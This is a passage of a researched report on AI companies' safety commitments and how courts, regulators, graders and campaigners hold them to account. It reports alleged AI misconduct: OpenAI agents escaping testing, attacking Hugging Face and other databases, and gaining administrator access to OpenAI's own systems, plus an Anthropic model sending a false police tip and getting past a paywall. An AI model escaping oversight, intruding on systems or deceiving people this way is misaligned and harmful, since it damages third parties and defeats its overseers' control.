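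No court ever decided the question. The US Supreme Court took Nike's appeal, heard arguments, and dismissed it in June 2003 without a ruling. That September Nike settled and agreed to pay $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factories. During the case, Nike withheld its corporate responsibility report. An obvious way for a company to guard against this kind of suit is to say less.

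An AI company's safety framework clearly describes the company's own operations, but it is less clear that the company writes it for customers, since many of its readers are researchers, officials and journalists. However, the court counted Nike's letters to universities as addressed to customers because their athletic departments bought a lot of shoes, and a large business choosing an AI model might well read a system card first.

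Promises are harder to sue over than descriptions. A description such as "We monitor our tests" is true or false when the company writes it. A promise such as "We will halt development" is misleading only if the company did not mean it at the time, or let people go on believing it after changing its mind. Anthropic's staff were discussing a looser policy more than a year before the company dropped its promise to pause, and a plaintiff would look for facts of that kind. But discussing a change isn't the same as deciding on it, and nobody in these suits is known to have claimed that Anthropic misled people in this way.

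The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency in the United States, has applied similar reasoning to privacy policies since the late 1990s. In 1998 it accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of passing on members' details after promising not to do so without permission. No general federal law required a website to have a privacy policy, but once GeoCities had published one, the FTC could treat a breach of it as deception.

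Such cases usually end in a settlement. A company rarely pays a fine for the first offence, but it accepts an order that can last 20 years, and breaking the order is expensive. The order obliges the company to keep commitments it could previously have changed at will. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion over alleged breaches of it.

The FTC has also acted against a company for rewriting its policy. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, changed its privacy policy to allow it to share customers' data, then applied the new policy to data collected under the old one. The FTC called this unfair, and Gateway settled in 2004. Anthropic's critics have a similar grievance about the pause, but Gateway's customers had given it their data under the old terms, and the public gave Anthropic nothing so definite. Employees who joined because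 of the old policy come closest to those customers, but they are not consumers.

In October 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked the FTC to act against OpenAI. Its *In re OpenAI* (2024) accuses the company of unfair and deceptive practices and asks for an injunction, the deletion of improperly obtained data and models, and a requirement to keep testing and monitoring for risks. These measures would have put OpenAI under an order much like Facebook's.

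The companies also have a good precedent. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled for Hewlett-Packard after shareholders sued because its chief executive had broken the ethics code that the company promoted. The judges thought such a code expressed what the company hoped for and did not guarantee that everyone followed it. An AI company could borrow this reasoning, although a securities case does not bind a court applying the UCL. The reasoning would suit Anthropic's roadmap goals, which the company labels "nonbinding", much better than a flat statement that a safeguard is in place.

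### California's case against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta had given AI companies notice that he would use existing laws. *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* states that the state's consumer protection, civil rights, competition and privacy laws already cover developers. His office had also recently used the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) in a data security case. According to Bloomberg Law's *California Sues 23andMe Over 2023 Breach of Millions’ DNA Data*, he accused the genetic testing company of telling customers there had been no security incident while it was negotiating with the hacker.

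The 31-page OpenAI complaint names as defendants the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the business it oversees. It makes claims under the UCL and public nuisance law. Its heading does not mention SB 53, but Bonta could still bring that law into the case, because a breach of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the UCL.

The UCL claim depends on OpenAI's statements that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to hold them. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), the complaint says OpenAI never put in place the continuous monitoring that one of those policies, the Preparedness Framework,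 called for.

To prove deception, the state has to show that OpenAI broke an internal rule and also that it told the public it was following the rule. The second part is easier to show if the rule is in a framework that OpenAI published. But OpenAI can still argue that a test is different from a deployment.

That answer would not be enough if the state can prove its allegation that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests took place under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has since said that its monitors did not cover the July tests. If it had explicitly promised constant oversight, the framework's definition of "deployment" would matter little.

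OpenAI admitted in a February system card that its protections against a misbehaving model were incomplete, which might help its defence. It could say that anyone who read its documents knew about the gap. The state could reply that the law protects ordinary customers, who don't read system cards, and that a reassuring general statement can mislead them regardless of the fine print.

According to the complaint, OpenAI "recently admitted" to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Agents allegedly attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and some broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access. The state's summary does not describe how serious the other incidents were, and they were not necessarily all attacks like the one on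 Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents allegedly took part. Still, the number of incidents makes it hard to present what happened in July as a freak accident.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. His office says its September subpoena produced only public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. A lawsuit should give the state a better chance of getting the rest, because a judge can order a company to hand over internal documents. Critics in earlier disputes, such as the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no way to force disclosure.

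### The remedies and OpenAI's reply

California wants a court order controlling how OpenAI tests its models, the surrender of improper gains, and an end to the alleged nuisance. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total depends on what a court counts as a violation. If each of the 80 incidents were one violation, the two defendants would together owe $400,000, less than the maximum for a single breach of SB 53.

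Penalties could be very large if the court counted violations by how many people the misleading statements reached. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 a violation. The potential for large penalties may be one reason to sue under a law that is nearly a century old rather than SB 53.

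The nuisance claim does not require a false statement. A public nuisance is something that harms health, property or comfort across a community, and California has extended the concept to products. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint because they, or firms they had taken over, had promoted it for homes while knowing it was dangerous. OpenAI's published warnings could serve as evidence of what it knew. The state says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI has been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly ten years.

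This claim looks more vulnerable than the other one. The complaint describes danger to power grids, hospitals and banks, but the incidents so far have been much smaller. Two days after the suit, OpenAI published rules under which training takes place offline, so it can now argue that a court has little left to stop. Bonta could answer that OpenAI can withdraw its own rules, and that only a court order would prevent this.

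OpenAI has so far replied through a spokesman, Drew Pusateri. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes him as saying that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. Barmann's *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (2026) quotes him as adding that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and has cooperated constructively with Bonta's office. The state's account of its subpoena contradicts his claim of cooperation. Pusateri did not say in these statements whether OpenAI's assurances had been true.

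The complaint about being singled out resembles the objection that Google was not the worst offender in 2025. It is a fair comment on Bonta's priorities but a weak legal defence, because competitors' similar problems don't excuse a company that misleads its customers. It might help a little against the nuisance claim, where industry norms can affect what counts as reasonable.

*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day of the suit OpenAI also announced that four outside evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. OpenAI almost certainly did not arrange this in a day. It may have expected a lawsuit, because it had known about the investigation since September, but it had also been rewriting its safety rules since August for other reasons.

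The case is pending. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta wrote in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags". A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer was not yet due on 5 December.

### The 2025 agreement

Bonta also has leverage over OpenAI that he gained a year before he sued. OpenAI began as a charity. It is registered in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states oversee how charities use their assets. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and it needed the two attorneys general not to block the change.

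After several young people died following long conversations with chatbots, the attorneys general of California and Delaware, Rob Bonta and Kathleen Jennings, wrote to OpenAI's board. In a passage published by MLex, they said that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that their offices would enforce it.

In October 2025, California attorney general Rob Bonta and Delaware attorney general Kathy Jennings let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead on conditions. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta signed a binding agreement that required, among other things, a committee to review the safety and security of each model. According to Jennings's statement on the restructuring, the committee could halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety matters,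 the business's directors had to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.

OpenAI had already promised much of this. In September 2024 it voluntarily announced that an independent committee of its board would be able to delay releases, but it could have abolished that committee at any time. A year later it made the same kind of commitment to two officials in return for something it badly wanted, and could no longer withdraw it quietly. No government gave the signatories of the Seoul commitments anything comparable in exchange, which helps explain why nobody can take them to court over those commitments.

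Even so, the agreement is poorly suited to the July attack. The committee's members are OpenAI directors. Its strongest power is over releases, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The public has no right to enforce the agreement, so its effect depends on how the two attorneys general use it. Bonta did not cite the agreement in the heading of his complaint.

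### Warnings used as evidence

A few days before California sued, four campaign groups filed a different kind of UCL claim in the same court against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups are Public Citizen (a long-established consumer group), the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lawyers include Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

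These groups argue that the companies told the truth about the danger and carried on regardless, whereas California argues that OpenAI falsely reassured the public. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* lists the companies' predictions of disaster and comments, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It also points to recent incidents, not all involving OpenAI. It cites press reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

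Some of the quotations are much better evidence than others. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Elon Musk said in 2014 that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". These remarks show that both men have worried about AI for a long time, but they give a judge little evidence about any model in use today. Dario Amodei's estimate last year of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" is more recent, though it is about AI in general.

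The strongest quotation comes from Anthropic's S-1, the registration document an American company files before it sells shares to the public. In an amended version dated 10 November 2026, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to cover. This is a formal statement by the company, which faces liability to investors if the document is misleading. But companies use this part of an S-1 to list everything that might go wrong, and the warning doesn't estimate how likely such a disaster is.

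Investors might have sued Anthropic if it had left the warning out. But nobody makes chief executives give odds on a catastrophe in interviews or blog posts. If plaintiffs can use such remarks as evidence, company lawyers will probably advise their clients to stop making them, and the public would learn less. Still, it would be strange if a company could escape responsibility for a danger by announcing it first.

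The groups face some obstacles that the state does not. Kasky could sue Nike as an ordinary member of the public, but since California's voters passed Proposition 64 in 2004, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. The state's Supreme Court made this easier for organisations in 2023, when it held that they can qualify by diverting staff and resources to deal with the practice they object to. Public Citizen and the others will probably have to show that they did something similar.

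The plaintiffs also have to persuade a judge that a court should grant the remedy they want. They seek an injunction and no money, and they write in their complaint that the companies "must be stopped". California courts can decline a case under the state's Unfair Competition Law if it would have them regulating a complicated industry. Ordering OpenAI to monitor its tests is well within a court's usual role, but telling five companies how to develop AI looks much more like legislating. The case is pending and had barely begun by early December.

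### Suits over the safety of ChatGPT

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026, in what Fortune (2026) reported as the first such suit by a state. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens with OpenAI's web page for parents and responds, "Not so." It also quotes OpenAI's claim that safety is "core to our mission", and alleges that ChatGPT has encouraged suicides and helped mass shooters. Eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, alleging that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. Both sets of claims are pending. They rest more on advertising and consumer advice than on safety frameworks, which makes them more conventional than California's case, since parents are plainly the customers OpenAI's page was meant to reach.

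Private plaintiffs have used OpenAI's promises too. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI failed to keep a safety commitment, and that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing of GPT-4o, an earlier model, into one week. It quotes an employee who said the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe. If the employee's account is accurate, it is valuable evidence because outsiders usually cannot see inside the company.

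The plaintiff in Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* goes furthest, asking for an order that would make OpenAI do what it has said it would. The remedies include bringing back its commitment to spend "20 percent of resources" on alignment and safety research, and carrying out the ideas in its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and Beyond*. The "20 percent" wording is looser than OpenAI's original promise in July 2023, which was to give one team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. OpenAI broke up the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received its share. A suit built on the exact promise would be narrower and stronger. The essay is a poor basis for a court order because it mostly describes hopes and principles.

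### The suit over slowing down

Other plaintiffs object to the leaders' calls for caution. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI business, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could hold safety talks, while Altman had said safety work could proceed without one.

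American antitrust law does not stop a company from deciding on its own to slow down and saying so, so the subscribers have to show that the companies had an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that it is not enough to allege that competitors behaved alike, because they may have reached the same decision separately. Public statements by several chief executives that they would welcome a slowdown are weak evidence of an agreement, although courts have sometimes treated public signals between rivals as part of the evidence for one. The subscribers would also have to show that the alleged agreement harmed them, for example by leaving them with worse products than competition would have produced. The suit is pending.

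Antitrust law threatens joint promises more than a company's own framework. In the Seoul commitments, for instance, competing companies promise to hold back models that are too risky. This is far from price fixing, because each company sets its own thresholds and governments asked for the promise. But campaigners want precise promises, and the more precise a joint promise to stop becomes, the more it looks like an agreement to limit what competitors sell.

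Anthropic's promise to delay a highly capable model if every relevant competitor is being careful raises a similar problem, though the company wrote it alone. A company can lawfully watch its rivals and react, but the quickest way to get strong evidence of a competitor's precautions is to ask, and the subscribers would want to see those conversations. In November Amodei described Anthropic's steps as unilateral and asked for laws that would bind everyone. Whatever his reasons, a company that acts alone or obeys a statute faces much less antitrust risk than one that has made an agreement with its rivals.

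## How often promises are kept, and what studies of other industries found

The disputes over Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic all began when something seemed to go wrong, so we can't tell from them how often AI companies keep their promises. A few groups of researchers have graded many companies at once, whether or not anyone had complained about them. Political scientists, sociologists and psychologists have also used decades of cases to study what happens when people hold a government or a company to its own words.

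### Half marks on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, came closest to counting kept promises. They split the eight 2023 commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company runs a bug bounty that covers its AI systems, and asked each question about all 16 signatories. Two researchers scored the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point on a question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Leaks and press reports did not count.

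The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for publishing safety evaluations.

Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company that kept its word without publishing the evidence scored zero, so a missing point doesn't prove a broken promise. This matters most for the security of model weights, the lowest-scoring commitment, because a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The paper gives two averages for that commitment, 17% and 23%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which is in a list of companies with no points but has full marks in a table.

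The scoring was generous in other places. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed four questions about labelling AI-made content. Without those questions, the average falls to about 47%. Some promises were so vague that almost any effort would satisfy them. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although Wang and colleagues noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

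The companies were scored only once, so the scores don't show whether any of them improved afterwards. A good score also did not guarantee good conduct. Google earned its point for publishing safety evaluations, but less than three months later it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing any.

It is also unclear how much of the companies' good conduct resulted from their promises. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories were already doing more of what the commitments required. They suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after signing, what they changed because they had signed.

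### Grades for the wording of safety frameworks

A company can also keep its promises by promising very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore graded the wording of 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Working at SaferAI, a research organisation that studies risk management, they scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 weighted criteria, using standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave fewer marks for "we may" than for "we will".

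Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best clause any of the 12 had written for each criterion would score 54%, so most of them could score much higher without writing anything new.

Scores were particularly low on the points critics most need. No company reached 25% for defining its acceptable level of risk in terms an outsider could check. All 12 scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish. SaferAI graded an earlier version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic has since made a promise of this kind to the formal reviewers of its Risk Reports.

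Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are better suited to companies still learning to manage these risks than to outsiders who want to hold those companies to account. They didn't say that helping companies learn was the wrong use for a framework. Rigid rules can be a bad idea when nobody knows which safeguards will work.

They also checked the simplest measure of compliance with the Seoul commitments, which is whether a company published a framework at all. The 12 companies they graded had done so, and they named six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. When the British government announced the pledge, it mentioned the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI before any other signatory.

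Stelling and colleagues checked only whether a commitment was there, not whether it was any good, so a company could score well with a threshold far too high to catch a dangerous model. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company that came third. A framework's wording is a poor guide to a company's conduct. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in these grades, but AI Lab Watch, which grades safety practices more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

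Scores did not rise after publication. SaferAI had graded Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI in July 2025, and none of the five scored higher in the later study. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and their scores fell as a result. The changes to xAI's draft were much as its critics had described, while Google's changes had attracted less attention.

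| Subject | Google's framework, version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for speeding up AI research | Substantially faster, "e.g. 2x", than in 2020–2024 | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
| Who reviews decisions | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Updates to a safety case | It "will be updated" | It "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Rivals' models | No provision | Google may consider how little its model adds to the risk from competitors |

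In each of the first three rows, Google replaced a commitment that critics could check with one that leaves room for argument about whether it was kept. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the changes. But the new version also covered more kinds of risk, including manipulation and models that resist human control, and precise rules may be harder to write for those risks.

### The AI Safety Index

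The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades the companies twice a year, so its grades can show a trend. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the fourth edition and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas, from test results and safety frameworks to whistleblowing and military work. Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave letter grades in the areas they knew. They decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then converted the letters to numbers and averaged them.

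| Company | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C | C |
| Meta | F | D | D | D+ |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D | D- |
| xAI | D- | D | D | F |

Most of these companies improved during 2025, in line with the institute's stated aim of creating "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. But some of the improvement may have come from disclosure rather than safer conduct, since the institute also surveys companies and passes their answers to the graders. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five companies had taken part in the December 2025 edition. Persuading a company to answer questions is an achievement, but a smaller one than persuading it to test its models better.

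The improvement stopped in 2026. Only Meta scored higher in July than in December. OpenAI's score fell by only a few hundredths of a point, enough to lower its grade from C+ to C, but xAI, which did not return the survey, dropped from fourth place to seventh. The institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and one expert was new to the panel, so stricter grading may explain part of the decline.

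The index is not neutral. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. One of the graders, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, whose general counsel has publicly accused OpenAI of breaking its framework. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot check whether she marked OpenAI harder than the other graders did. The index also uses evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed.

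The panel's main finding on promises was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios reported the finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Such publicity makes abandoning a promise more damaging for a company, but it came after these companies had already done so.

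### How governments were caught by their own words

A bad grade does little harm to a company unless people it cares about take notice. *The Community Trap*, by the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig (2001), examines a case in which powerful governments did something they didn't want to do, largely because of what they had said before. In March 1998, the European Union opened membership talks with the Czech Republic, Estonia, Hungary, Poland and Slovenia. France, Spain and several other members stood to lose influence or money from the EU budget, and the applicants had almost nothing to bargain with.

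His answer was "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments based on shared norms. For decades, West European governments had described their community as open to all the continent's democracies and blamed the Soviet Union for keeping Eastern Europe out. When Soviet control ended, the applicants and their supporters inside the EU cited these statements. The reluctant governments could not refuse outright without suggesting that they had never meant them. Other scholars call this rhetorical entrapment.

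Schimmelfennig's study is the clearest account of how a promise makes a visible gap between words and conduct more damaging. The reluctant members' interests had not changed, but saying no had become embarrassing. He reached this conclusion by showing that bargaining power could not explain the outcome and then tracing the governments' arguments. Because the study covers one case, it shows that entrapment can happen but not how often it does.

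The applicants also got less than they wanted from entrapment. They became members, but the older members started the newcomers' farmers on a quarter of the usual direct payments and could restrict their workers' movement for up to seven years. Google's response to the parliamentarians' letter was similarly partial.

More recent work has looked at when the tactic fails. Leuffen, Dimitrova and colleagues (2024), in *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, tested the theory against the EU and NATO enlargement debates since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They found strong support for the theory but thought that populist rivals and more politicised debates limited its reach. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, co-author Thomas Risse argues that the tactic works only on opponents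 who share the community's identity.

Risse's condition helps explain why the same tactic works so differently on different AI companies. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company and has recruited people who believe this. Its staff replied at length to criticism over the abandoned pause. xAI had much less of a careful image to protect in 2025, and it mostly ignored its critics.

AI companies also have nothing like the EU, where governments negotiate with each other constantly. An EU government that breaks its word in one negotiation is in a weaker position in the next, and citing another government's broken promise as an excuse would have made it look worse. AI companies are competitors, and a rival may be pleased when one of them loosens its rules, because it can then do the same. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all written clauses that let them take weaker safeguards elsewhere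 into account.

### Promises without enforcement

Human rights treaties resemble the Seoul commitments in that governments give up little by signing them and usually face no penalty for breaking them. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005) studied about 150 states between 1976 and 1999. It compared how many of the main United Nations human rights treaties each state had ratified with how badly the state repressed its people, controlling for factors such as wealth, democracy and war.

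States that ratified more human rights treaties did not treat their people better, and sometimes treated them worse, but states whose citizens had more links to international campaign groups did improve. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui called this the "paradox of empty promises". They argued that governments often signed for show, but that signing helped make human rights a standard campaigners could use against them.

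Signing a commitment may, by itself, reveal very little about whether the signer is sincere. Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer, in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation*, found that governments with terrible records ratified treaties at about the same rate as governments with good ones. The White House commitments were a better signal, since companies that signed early also scored higher. But the White House chose to first approach companies that already had large safety teams.

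The political scientist Christopher Fariss disputes the pessimistic half of this result. He argued in 2014 that monitors had become stricter, so the same conduct earned a worse score in 1999 than in 1976. After correcting for this in later work, he found that states that ratified more treaties respected rights more. Grading in the AI Safety Index could easily become stricter in the same way. Its graders know more each year and the institute adds new indicators, so a company that changed nothing would probably get a lower mark in 2026 than in 2024.

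Companies have made empty promises too. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry drew up a code of conduct called Responsible Care. Members promised to improve their environmental and safety practices, but no outsider checked whether they did, and the trade association had no real penalties for members that didn't. In 2000 management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members. They found that members had not improved faster, and some evidence that they had improved more slowly. The association later made independent certification a condition of membership.

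Responsible Care is the closest of these precedents to the AI pledges, because competitors signed a common promise after public alarm and each reported on itself. It suggests that the outside auditors due by the end of December 2026 could matter more than any new wording in the pledges. But regulators already collected figures on chemical plants' emissions. Auditors of AI companies will have to judge whether a model is dangerous, and experts still disagree about how to measure that.

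Promises work partly by giving allies who have never met, such as campaigners, lawyers and dissatisfied officials, the same standard to cite. In a repressive state, these allies often live among the victims and can document abuse themselves. Campaigners cannot watch an AI company's training runs, so its most useful critics are often its own staff, who can see what happens inside and are expensive to replace. A written promise helps staff too, as Anthropic's old policy did when its safety staff needed other teams to cooperate.

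### Whom campaigners choose, and why hypocrisy angers people

In 2014 the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child published *Shaming the Corporation*, a study of the anti-sweatshop movement of the 1990s. They followed large American clothing and footwear companies and retailers over several years and recorded which of them attracted protests. Campaigners targeted companies that were powerful in their market and companies whose image made them, in Bartley and Child's word, "shamable". How much a company bought from abroad did not explain the pattern, as it should have if campaigners had simply been reacting against globalisation.

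PauseAI had similar reasons for choosing Google over companies with worse records. This was a sensible use of a small group's time, but it makes the number of complaints against a company a poor measure of its conduct. It also puts almost no pressure on some developers. DeepSeek has published no framework and did not sign the Seoul commitments, so critics have very few promises to hold it to, even though the AI Safety Index gives it an F.

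Shoppers could also punish a clothing brand by buying from another one. Much of an AI company's income comes from businesses that have built its models into their own software, and switching is harder for them. They may also care more about price and reliability than about whether a model card is published late. Investors are another possible audience for criticism, as xAI's critics recognised when SpaceX was preparing to go public.

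In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (2017), Jillian Jordan and fellow psychologists reported five experiments in which people read about characters who condemned some kind of bad behaviour, and then judged those characters.

- Condemning the behaviour made a character seem moral, and did so more convincingly than a direct claim to behave well.
- When it turned out that the character did the same thing, people judged the hypocrite more harshly than someone who had simply lied about behaving well.
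- If the character had admitted to the behaviour while condemning it, people did not judge the character badly. Admitting to some unrelated fault did not help.

They concluded that people resent the false signal more than the inconsistency. Hypocrites get credit for virtue they don't have.

This fits the reaction to Anthropic well. Even critics who thought the old promise to pause was unworkable were angry that the company had been trusted for years because of it. It may also explain why Zvi Mowshowitz warmed to the Risk Reports. OpenAI got less credit for admitting the gap in its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, probably because it also denied having promised those safeguards.

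The experiments suggest that companies should admit their failings early, but the participants read short stories about individuals and had nothing at stake. Someone who depends on a company to keep a dangerous model secure has a reason to mind the failing itself, even if the company admits it. Admitting a failing can also carry legal risk, since California can quote OpenAI's admissions in court.

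### Learning to promise less

Companies can also avoid charges of hypocrisy by saying less about their virtues. In *Strategic Silence* (2018), Chad Carlos and Ben Lewis studied large American companies in the Dow Jones Sustainability Index, a list of companies with strong environmental and social records. Many advertised their place in the index, but Carlos and Lewis found that companies with more reason to fear looking like hypocrites were more likely to keep quiet about it. Nike had made a similar choice when it withheld its corporate responsibility report during *Kasky v. Nike*.

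Google's revised framework, Anthropic's rewritten promise to pause and OpenAI's thinner document for California's law all seem to respond to criticism by promising less, though this isn't proven. Anthropic's stated reasons had more to do with its competitors and the difficulty of testing, and companies' lawyers probably worry more about legal penalties than about bad headlines.

The companies in Carlos and Lewis's study had already done the work, so the public lost only information when they stayed silent. An AI company that deletes a promise may also stop doing the work. Staff who want more time for testing lose the rule they would have cited, and managers under pressure to release a model have one less reason to wait.

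AI companies can also change their promises much more easily than governments can. A government can leave a human rights treaty but cannot edit it on its own, so campaigners have been able to quote the same articles for decades. An AI company can rewrite its safety framework whenever it likes. It cannot rewrite the Seoul or White House commitments alone, but those are the vaguest of its commitments.

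SB 53 bars large developers from staying completely silent, but it does much less to stop them from writing a weaker framework. Its requirement to justify material changes would still have helped with Google's revision, because the company would have had to explain publicly why it removed "2x".
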